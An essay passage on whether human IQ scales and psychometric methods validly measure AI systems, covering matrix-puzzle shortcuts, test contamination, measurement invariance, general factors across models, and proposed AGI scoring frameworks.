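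Hernández-Orallo had learned this from his own work. In 1998 he and a colleague published a test made up of series, and they calculated the difficulty of each series mathematically rather than from how many people got it right. People's scores on the test correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but the Perl program scored slightly better than people on it too.

The CAPTCHA argument works against a battery of tests chosen because machines cannot do them. It is weaker against a broad battery whose questions psychologists choose in advance, for reasons unrelated to machines. The Perl program would probably have failed such a battery, since it scored about 60 on two of the twelve tests it took. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also objected more generally that there is no norm group of machines. Someone can write a program that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right, so the order of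 difficulty for people need not apply to machines.

### Two shortcuts in matrix puzzles

The Perl program's rules were visible in its code, but neural networks are harder to interpret. A neural network is a program with many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network gives the right answers to a large set of examples. A network that solves new matrices may have found a shortcut, a way of getting the right answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure. It might still appear to have learned to reason about the matrices, because nobody wrote its rules.

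RAVEN, a large computer-generated collection of matrix puzzles for training networks, had a flaw in its answer options. The generator made each wrong option by changing one feature of the right one. Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle, and the wrong options are a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Three of the four options are large, three are black and three are triangles, so anyone who picks the option with the most common features will be right without looking at the matrix. Researchers trained networks on the options alone, and the networks still chose correctly far more often than chance. With a more balanced set of wrong options, this advantage disappeared.

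*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett and colleagues, 2018), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a different kind of failure. The researchers generated their own matrix puzzles, each from one to four combinations of a rule, an object and an attribute. The combination "progression, shape, colour", for example, produces shapes that get steadily darker or lighter along a row. Features that the rules did not govern could vary at random as a distraction. The network had to choose among eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

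The researchers could control exactly what a network was trained on. In one condition, they left out certain combinations of rule and attribute. A network might be trained on progressions in the size of shapes and on other rules about their colour, but be given a progression in colour only in the test. Someone who understands what a progression is should have little trouble with this. *Slot Abstractors* (2024) lists seven such conditions in the dataset, each separating the test from the training in a different way.

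According to the World Economic Forum's *DeepMind created an IQ test for AI*, the networks answered 75% of the problems correctly when training and test used the same abstract factors. They did very poorly when the factors differed, even if the difference was as small as training on dark objects and testing on light ones. The networks had learned something that worked for the familiar puzzles, but not a general idea of progression that they could apply to a new attribute. The best network also relied heavily on receiving the parts of the puzzle already separated, according to *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020).

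The familiar puzzles soon stopped being difficult. Jahrens and Martinetz (2020), in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, reached 98.0% with a new design. They reported a previous best of 62.6%, which is lower than the World Economic Forum's figure. The held-out combinations remained a separate problem, and *Slot Abstractors* still used them to compare networks in 2024. In 2025, *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* called it a central challenge to build networks that can apply a known relation to a new attribute, as people readily do.

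### Language models and published tests

Language models are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text, first to predict the next piece of text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this text comes from the internet, which has many IQ-style questions with answers and explanations. Researchers call it contamination when a test's questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data. A contaminated model can do well on the test by recalling answers instead of working them out.

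One way to look for contamination is to compare a model's scores on a public test and an unpublished one. The website TrackingAI gives models the free online test from the high-IQ society Mensa Norway and an offline test that it keeps private. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, o3 scored 136 on the public test in 2025 and 116 on the offline one. A score of 136 is higher than about 99% of people's scores, and 116 is higher than about 86%.

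Contamination would explain such a 20-point gap, but so would a harder offline test. Checking this would require giving both tests to the same group of people. If they averaged the same on both, the gap would reflect something about the model. Some or all of it would come from the tests if people also did worse on the offline one.

*IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) found a pronounced upward trend in scores on both kinds of test in a secondary analysis of online and offline results. *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (Pulse, 2026) reports that by April 2026, Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT 5.4 Pro (Vision) shared the top score of 145 on the Mensa Norway test, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 141. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* gives an older model, GPT-5.2 Pro, 147 on the same test, so these rankings are not fully consistent. Differences of a few points this high on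 the scale may come down to a single question.

AIgazine's *AI models hit 98th percentile as new offline test shows Mensa-level scores* reports that models have reached an IQ of about 131, the level at which Mensa admits people, on an offline test with unpublished questions. The report comes from a minor trade site and needs independent confirmation. If the report is right, memorised answers can no longer explain most of the high scores.

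Researchers can also look for contamination by rewording questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this with MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam of academic and professional knowledge. Across six models, accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. In a separate experiment, 72.5% of the questions triggered signs of memorisation. These figures do not carry over to IQ tests, because knowledge questions depend on memory far more than matrix puzzles do. But they suggest that contamination can inflate a score considerably without accounting for all of it.

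Models can also learn how a test works without being able to recite it. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined questionnaires on personality and moral values. On one of them, GPT-4o matched every item to the trait it measures but recalled key information from the items in only 36% of attempts.

Training may similarly help a model pass an IQ test without general intelligence. Keeping the questions secret prevents it from memorising the answers, but the five rules behind Raven's matrices were published in 1990, and new matrices usually follow them. A model trained on thousands of matrix puzzles has had far more of the coaching that worried Stern than any child he tested, even if every test question is new to it.

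### Does the argument apply to general-purpose models?

The Perl program shows that a machine can score well without general intelligence, though a machine that scores well may still have it. There is a strong argument that today's models are a different case. Sanghi and Dowe wrote rules for number series because IQ tests contain them, but nobody had to write such rules into o3. The same model can solve a matrix puzzle, write software, translate a letter and explain a contract, and its developers did not build it around any of these tasks.

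Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, observed that when a system contains a lot of built-in knowledge for one task, its score is really an evaluation of the researchers who designed it. In this sense, it was the team behind IBM's chess computer Deep Blue that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. Similarly, the Perl program's IQ of 96 is mostly evidence that its programmers understood IQ tests. It is much less plausible to credit a language model's developers with solving a puzzle they have never seen.

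Language models are also far less brittle than Sanghi and Dowe's Perl program, which they acknowledged would fail after a small change in the format of a question. The six models in the MMLU experiment lost some accuracy when the wording changed, but they could still answer most of the questions they had answered before. A system that handles many kinds of task in many wordings has at least some of the breadth that the Perl program lacked.

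This reply shows that a language model's score need not be as uninformative as the Perl program's, but it doesn't establish that the score means what it would for a person. A model can be well prepared for a test that nobody built it to pass, because its training data may include puzzle books, solution guides and explanations of the rules. Matrices indicate fluid ability in people partly because most people have rarely practised them. If a model has practised them extensively, the same answers may reflect crystallised ability instead.

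Researchers can tell which ability the Perl program uses by reading its code. A language model has billions of weights and no readable list of rules, so they have to rely mainly on its behaviour. A high score on unpublished matrices is evidence that the model can apply known kinds of rule to new figures, which the DeepMind networks show is not trivial. To test whether it can also work out an unfamiliar kind of rule, researchers need puzzles whose rules are new to the model. They also need some assurance that its developers have not trained it on similar puzzles, which has been difficult to get even for the ARC puzzles, a set designed to resist preparation.

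## Why a human IQ scale does not carry over to machines

Psychologists use a person's results on a few kinds of question to estimate how that person would do on many others. This works because mental abilities correlate in people, but they need not correlate in the same way in machines. Even if a model solves matrix puzzles that nobody could have prepared it for, this does not by itself show that it would do well on other kinds of question.

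### Predicting one ability from another

If psychologists know how strongly two tests correlate, they can estimate a person's result on one from the result on the other:

expected standing on test B = correlation × standing on test A

Suppose people's scores on matrix and vocabulary tests correlate at 0.7. Someone who scores 2 standard deviations above average on matrices has an IQ of 130 on that test. On vocabulary, such people should average 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 121. This is closer to 100 than their matrix score because some of what raises a matrix score, such as practice with puzzles or luck on the day, doesn't raise a vocabulary score. Individuals vary around 121, and about two-thirds of them would score between 110 and 132. Most pairs of tests correlate less strongly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*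 (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation at 0.45 to 0.50 in people. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected vocabulary score is 115.

Psychologists find the correlation between matrix and vocabulary scores by giving both tests to a large sample of people. It holds for a new person because that person resembles the sample, but a program built to solve matrices doesn't resemble those people. The program by Lovett and Forbus did better than the average American adult on Raven's matrices, so the correlation predicts that it has an above-average vocabulary, even though it cannot define any words.

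Language models are harder to judge because they can define words and do much else. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* gives the example of the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. A student who does well will probably make a competent lawyer, whereas a model that does well can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions but may be unable to counsel a nervous client or use judgment in an ambiguous situation. A model that answers these questions well can probably answer similar ones too, so the article overstates its case when it concludes that for AI the exam measures only performance on the exam. But only further tests can establish how far the skill extends.

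Inferring one skill from another is risky in AI systems because their abilities can be uneven, or "jagged", as Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call it in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. A person who knows enough law to pass the bar exam is very unlikely to make up a case by accident, but *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) mentions three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI.

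### A common opportunity to learn

People who score high on a test must also have done so in much the same way. Colvin wrote in 1921 that the validity of all mental testing depends on test-takers having had a "common opportunity to learn" what the tests require. He included questions that call for ingenuity, because a person must still have learned the elements of the problem. He thought that even ordinary school tests measured innate intelligence reasonably well within one school group, because the pupils had all had much the same training, so those who had learned less had less capacity to learn.

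Developers train large language models on trillions of words, far more than a person could read in a lifetime. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about three billion in seventy years. A large vocabulary can be a sign of quick learning in a child, but a model may have learned a word from thousands of examples in its training data. In Colvin's classroom, a pupil who needed a thousand times as many lessons as the others to reach the same level would count as the slowest learner.

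That comparison is a little unfair to the model, because a child also sees and touches the things that words refer to. For the same reason, subtracting a fixed amount from a model's score could not correct for how much it has read. The model has a large advantage on facts that often appear in print and possibly a disadvantage on things that people learn by handling objects, so a tester would need a different correction for every question.

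### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a milder form of this problem whenever they give one test to two groups of people, such as native and non-native speakers of English. They call a test measurement invariant if equal scores reflect equal ability in both groups. Sühr and colleagues write the relation between ability and the answer to question *i* as:

answer *i* = *αᵢ* + *λᵢ* × ability + noise

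Here *αᵢ* is the result to expect from someone of average ability, and *λᵢ* is the loading, which indicates how strongly the answer depends on the ability. The test is invariant if

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability, g for the group and F for the distribution of the answers. In words, among people with the same ability, those in one group get the same spread of results as everyone else.

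Suppose that in the general population, the average score on a 40-question test is 20, and each standard deviation of ability adds 5 points. A score of 30 then indicates an ability 2 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 130. Now suppose a second group has had coaching that adds 8 points to everyone's score. Someone of average ability would score 28 after this coaching, so a score of 30 in that group corresponds to an IQ of only 106. The loading, or the number of points each standard deviation of ability adds, can also differ between groups. If it were only half a point in some group, the test would hardly measure that ability there.

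Researchers check for invariance by estimating these numbers separately in each group and comparing them. A statistically significant difference means that the test is not fully invariant, though weaker forms of invariance require only the loadings to match. Comparing people with language models adds a further difficulty, because the equation assumes that both groups have the ability in question. Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a model lacks a trait. Researchers can only test whether the trait explains the model's answers as well as it explains people's.

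Sühr and colleagues found that the loadings on a personality questionnaire differed between language models and people. Average scores can hide such a difference. Suppose a model answers "agree" to everything, including both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The scoring reverses the second answer, so the two average to 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Human averages in one reference sample range from 2.89 to 3.66, depending on the trait, so the model appears to have a typical human personality. Sühr and colleagues report that some models do repeat the same answer in this way.

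The failure of invariance for personality makes it doubtful for intelligence but does not settle the matter, because a personality questionnaire has no right answers and a model cannot do well on matrices by always choosing the same option. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, gave nine models questions based on CHC theory, the hierarchy of human abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an IQ of 121.4 with the usual formula and 80.7 with a method that accounts for each question's difficulty. This is weak evidence because the paper contradicts itself. It reports that every model's answers to the knowledge questions matched the expected wording perfectly, but its example is an answer that did not match.

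Invariance can also fail between two models. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a prompt designed to measure uncertainty in one model may measure another model's policy on refusing requests. The academic exam MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so an improvement of ten percentage points adds about 176 right answers in law but only 30 in chemistry. Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to say that extra training in law raises a model's general intelligence, although it raises the average score. They suggest giving all models the same preparation before comparing them, for instance by training each one further on the test task. That would come close to Colvin's school group, and it is far easier with models than with people.

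### The case for AI-specific tests

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI and develop AI-specific tests instead. They compare the current practice to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

One argument against applying a human IQ scale to machines is that psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and a language model does not belong to it. Another is that, even if the calibration fit, the trait it measures is a summary of human behaviour, which depends on having a body and living among other people. Models may differ from one another in other ways, so researchers should first identify those differences and then build tests for them.

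Sühr and colleagues admit that this is difficult. Researchers have not agreed whether a model is more like one person or like a population, since its answers can change with the character it is told to play. It is also unclear what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500, but many are variants of a few originals, and new models appear so quickly that any norms would soon be out of date.

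Sühr and colleagues show that a human test needs new validation before anyone interprets a model's score as a measure of a human trait. They don't show that the validation would fail, so their argument doesn't fully support their call to stop using human tests. A purpose-built test would need validation too. Sühr and colleagues also hold that any measure called "machine intelligence" should correlate strongly with signs of intelligence as people ordinarily understand it, which makes it hard to abandon the human concept altogether.

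Moritz Hardt, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2025 that existing tests have driven progress because they rank models reliably, even if the scores themselves mean little. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this but reply that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, a condition that a ranking including people does not meet.

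### The AI IQ site

In May 2026, the engineer and investor Ryan Shea launched AI IQ, a website that places more than 50 language models on the human bell curve for IQ. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) reports that the site places the models using their results on 12 benchmarks (standard test sets in AI research) in four areas, rather than giving them an IQ test.

| Area | Benchmarks | What the models do |
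|---|---|---|
| Abstract | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples |
| Mathematical | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4, AIME, ProofBench | Solve competition and research-level problems and write proofs |
| Programming | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified, SciCode | Repair software, operate a computer by text commands and write scientific code |
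| Academic | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, GPQA Diamond | Answer expert-level questions, mostly in the sciences |

The site converts each benchmark score into an IQ with a curve that Shea calibrated by hand. Benchmarks that are easier or more prone to contamination have lower ceilings, so a model cannot get a high IQ from them alone. A model needs results in at least two of the four areas, and missing results lower its score. The last step is a plain average:

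IQ = ¼ × (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic)

In mid-May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with about 136, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 with about 132.

Shea wanted to replace complicated benchmark tables with something people could understand at a glance. According to Digital Today, he also wanted to show how scores change over time and how much it costs to use a given level of intelligence. Some business users welcomed the charts for this reason. According to *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale*, the site itself calls human IQ a metaphor.

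AI IQ has no norm group, so its hand-calibrated curves alone determine which raw score counts as 100 and which as 130. If a different curve lowered GPT-5.5's score in the abstract area by 20 points, its overall IQ would fall by 5 points, more than its lead over Opus 4.7. VentureBeat reports that Shea shows the shape of each curve but has not published the raw data or the exact conversions, so outsiders cannot fully check them.

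Averaging four IQs does not produce an IQ either. Few people are far above average in four areas at once, so a person who scores that high in all four has an overall IQ above the average of the four scores. If the areas correlate at 0.5, a person who scores 130 in each has an overall IQ of about 138. By the same calculation, a person with GPT-5.5's average of 136 would have an IQ of about 145.

The lower end of the scale is even harder to interpret. AI IQ gives GPT-4-turbo, a leading model of late 2023, a score of about 75. People who score that low usually have serious difficulty at school, but GPT-4-turbo could write working computer programs and translate between many languages. So the human scale can understate a model's abilities as well as overstate them.

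Most critics objected to using a single number at all. One pointed out that GPT-5.5 has reached the ceiling of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but still fails half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks. Another asked why Shea did not give the models an official Mensa-grade test. Such a test would supply a human norm group, but it would cover only abstract puzzles, and the people in that group would not have had a model's training.

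A single number can be useful without a comparison to people. The research institute Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one index, but it states that the scale is arbitrary. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience. Readers can still see which model is ahead and whether progress is speeding up.

### A common factor across language models

Giving a model a single score makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. There is considerable evidence that they do. Ilić and Gignac collected results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. They removed close copies and compared the remaining 591 models on 12 tests of reading, mathematics, commonsense reasoning and specialist knowledge. All the tests correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73. A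 single factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores between models.

Later studies found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed 19 models with results on all five of its main benchmarks.

| Study | Sample | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
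|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| Human studies, according to Ilić and Gignac | People | Varies | 40–50% |

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor, plus some extra overlap between two tests that both rely on knowledge. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three factors were stronger than chance would produce.

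These results partly restore the case for inferring one ability from another. With a correlation of 0.73, a model that is 2 standard deviations above the average model on one test should be about 1.5 above it on another. But this only predicts how a model compares with other models. A model that beats 98% of other models may not beat 98% of people, and a factor analysis of models can't convert one ranking into the other. Such an analysis could support an IQ scale normed on models, but not the human scale that AI IQ uses.

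The higher percentages do not mean that models have more general minds than people. Models don't get tired, and half of Ilić and Gignac's tests had more than about 300 questions, so chance affected the scores very little. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than in people. The battery was also narrow. It had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and Ilić and Gignac considered none of its tests a good measure of fluid ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its own strong factor partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

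### General ability or model scale

A common factor may also come from a shared cause. In a primary school, children with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. IQ tests avoid this by comparing children of the same age. Factor analyses of language models usually mix small and large, old and new models, so the first factor may reflect little more than how much computing power and text went into training each one.

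Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of parameters (its adjustable weights) correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, which is too weak to explain by itself why the tests correlate so strongly. Their tests had an average loading of 0.81 on that factor, so the number of parameters should correlate with a typical test at about 0.54 × 0.81 = 0.44. If the number of parameters were all that connected two such tests, they would correlate at only 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.19, far below the observed 0.73. But the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale, because a small model trained on more text can outperform a larger one. Total computing power might explain considerably more.

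In the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the main factor in an ordinary factor analysis of language models is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several separate capabilities, which determine test scores with some error. The model removed the dominant factor and, after accounting for complexity, fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis did. It also predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately than an existing method based on scale.

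Even if scale turns out to be the main cause, larger models may still have more general ability. Scale might let a model learn methods that work across many subjects, and would then cause general ability, much as growing older does in children. But scale could also produce a common factor without such methods. Large libraries hold answers to more questions than small ones in law, medicine and history alike, so a factor analysis of libraries would find a strong general factor even though libraries cannot reason. The correlations alone cannot show which description fits language models better, so Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training.

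Release dates raise a similar problem, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer therefore also analysed each release period separately, using four benchmarks. The first factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, so it was not simply a result of mixing old models with much newer ones. It explained 80% among the next seven models and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that abilities are becoming more specialised. Four models are too few to confirm this, because even random scores would produce a large first factor in such a small sample. If larger samples show the same decline, a single number will describe the newer models less well than it described the earlier ones.

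## Scoring AI on a full battery of human abilities

If the abilities of newer models are diverging, one remedy is to report a score for each ability instead of a single number. Psychologists already do this when they assess individuals, because a single IQ hides unevenness like that which Stern found in one of two children with the same mental age. In October 2025, 33 researchers published a profile of this kind for AI systems, and in March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed another.

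### The CHC hierarchy

The categories in the 2025 profile come from CHC theory, which combines the work of Raymond Cattell, his student John Horn and the psychologist John Carroll. The theory has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a set of examples or remembering which word went with which picture. The middle level contains the broad abilities, including Cattell's fluid and crystallised ability, memory, visual processing and speed. The top level is g.

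Psychologists arrived at this arrangement by factor analysis. If two memory tests correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a vocabulary test, this suggests that the memory tests share a broad ability that vocabulary tests draw on less.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues chose CHC theory because they consider it the best-supported model of human intelligence. They report that almost all major clinical IQ tests have moved towards it since the late 1990s, openly or implicitly. The theory therefore comes with many tasks that psychologists have already tried on people.

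### The test in "A Definition of AGI"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI system with broad ability comparable to a human's, but researchers dispute the exact definition. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria shift whenever machines master another task. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Full marks require more than a college degree, because the imagined adult has mastered everything on the test. But a system still only has to match one person's abilities, not the combined knowledge of all experts. The definition leaves out physical skills and economic value.

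The test has ten domains worth ten points each, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave them equal weight to reward breadth.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
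| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
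| Auditory processing | Decide which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain divides into narrower abilities with their own weights. On-the-spot reasoning gives four points for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and "adaptation". The adaptation task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which neuropsychologists use with patients. The test-taker sorts cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols, and the examiner says only whether each choice is right. After a while the examiner changes the rule without warning, so the test-taker has to notice that the old rule has stopped working and look for another. Few short tests come closer to Stern's definition, but this one is worth a single point out of a hundred.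 GPT-5 did not get it. (On-the-spot reasoning as a whole has a better claim to Stern's definition, since the paper describes it as solving novel problems that habit cannot solve.)

The tasks are modeled on human tests, but there is no fixed exam. The paper describes each task and gives examples, and evaluators may use the best test questions available at the time. They should also reword questions to check for contamination. This flexibility keeps the test from going out of date when one dataset leaks, but it makes the scores less precise. Evaluators have to judge whether a model can do a task, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may reach different totals. An earlier total for GPT-5 was 58.

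### What the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 reflect

At least 12 of the 30 points in the jump from 27 to 57 come from tasks that involve images or sound, so the jump does not show that intelligence doubled. GPT-4 scored zero in the visual and auditory domains because the version that Hendrycks and colleagues assessed could not process images or sound. Most of the other gains were in reasoning and mathematics.

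*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), by Adam Khoja, one of the 33 researchers, and the writer Laura Hiscott, examines GPT-5's remaining weaknesses one at a time. On a spatial reasoning test, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with 43.8% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and an average of 88.9% for people. In memory retrieval, GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. It hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in one factual test. Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often, so Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to reduce the problem.

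They do not expect the same for long-term memory storage, the only domain in which both models scored zero. Developers stop adjusting a model's weights once training ends, so it keeps nothing from a conversation unless someone supplies the text again. Current systems get round this with a long context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once, or by searching a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". A model can read a whole company handbook before every answer, but this is slow and expensive, and they argue that it fails when the relevant experience runs to weeks. (How much this gap matters for Stern's adaptability is a separate question.)

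These figures are old by the standards of the field. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for models released in 2026. Khoja, one of the test's designers, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In an undated note to a repost of his article with Hiscott, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast.

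### The dispute over averaging

A system that scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 81%, the same as a system that scores 81% in all ten. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, distinguishes them. It is still 81% for the second system but 0% for the first, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn against relying on it. A system could score 90 overall with a zero in memory storage and be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the profile along with the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. If that comparison is right, an average is a questionable way to measure intelligence.

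Fares Fourati of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia turned this into a formula. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the generalised mean, which has an adjustable exponent *p*:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here *s₁* to *s₁₀* are the scores in the ten domains. With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as *p* gets smaller, low scores weigh more heavily. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean. *p* = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. In the example with nine scores of 90% and one zero, *p* = 0.5 gives 73%, between the arithmetic mean of 81% and the geometric mean of 0%.

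No value of *p* is obviously the right one, so Fourati averages over the whole range from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ × ∫ AGIₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The result is half the area under the AGIₚ curve. A system with the same score in every domain has a flat curve and a result equal to its arithmetic mean, while uneven scores bring the result below the mean. Fourati rescored both models this way, using the earlier total of 58 for GPT-5.

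| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% should really be 0%, since the model has a zero in memory storage. Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, about a millionth of full marks, to keep the calculation from breaking down. If the replacement were 1% of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39%. The coherence score depends less on this replacement value and would be about 22% with a true zero, but it is also extremely sensitive to small changes in the lowest scores. If GPT-5 had 1% in memory storage, its arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a point and its coherence score by about twelve points, to 36%. Graders who award whole points on their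 own judgment cannot measure differences that small.

Fourati mainly argues that human abilities depend on one another. Poor working memory holds back reasoning, for instance, and a severe deficit in one area usually impairs a person's life as a whole. But if GPT-5's lack of lasting memory held back its other abilities on this test, it should score lower on them, and it gets full marks in mathematics. The lack of memory presumably hurts its performance on long tasks that need several abilities together. The test contains few of these, and giving the model such tasks would measure the effect more directly than a stricter average of scores on short ones.

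A strict average also gives absurd results for some people. Someone blind from birth would score zero in visual processing, so their geometric mean would be zero even with full marks in everything else. Nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence, though severe amnesia would be a more plausible reason to doubt it. How much a zero matters therefore depends on the domain, but Fourati's formula treats all ten domains alike, as the arithmetic mean does.

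Scores also depend on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5's 70% in on-the-spot reasoning is an average that includes the zero for card sorting. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean would reduce it to 19%, and that the model's 60% in auditory processing would fall almost to nothing. Dividing the abilities further would probably reveal more zeros, in people as well as machines. Spearman's comparison with the average physical level of England applies here, because that average depends on which points the surveyor picks.

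As outside support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than its arithmetic mean of 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. For GPT-4, Fourati uses a different test, on which the model scored about 6%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated tests have no common scale, and an easier set of puzzles would have matched the arithmetic mean instead. Fourati's second example shows how much the coherence score depends on the choice of tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 67% over 17 standard benchmarks, but none of them tests whether a model retains what it learns from one day to the next.

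### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind framework that reports a profile of abilities instead of a total score, which would have to be some kind of average. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped to popularise the term AGI, is a co-author. The framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and suppressing a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

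Evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Its developers must not have seen the tasks, and an independent party should check them. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
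|---|---|---|
| Origin of the categories | CHC theory | Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science in general |
| Human standard | An imagined well-educated adult | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education |
| Result | Points out of 100, with a profile | A percentile for each faculty |
| Speed | One of the ten domains | A separate measurement |
| Bodily movement | Left out | Part of generation |
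| Systems scored in the paper | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None |

The human sample is the main improvement. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, including the 2025 definition, for lacking robust comparisons with people. With a human sample, researchers can check whether a supposedly easy task is easy for people. The sample also brings back a scale based on rank, like that of an IQ test, but with a separate rank for each faculty.

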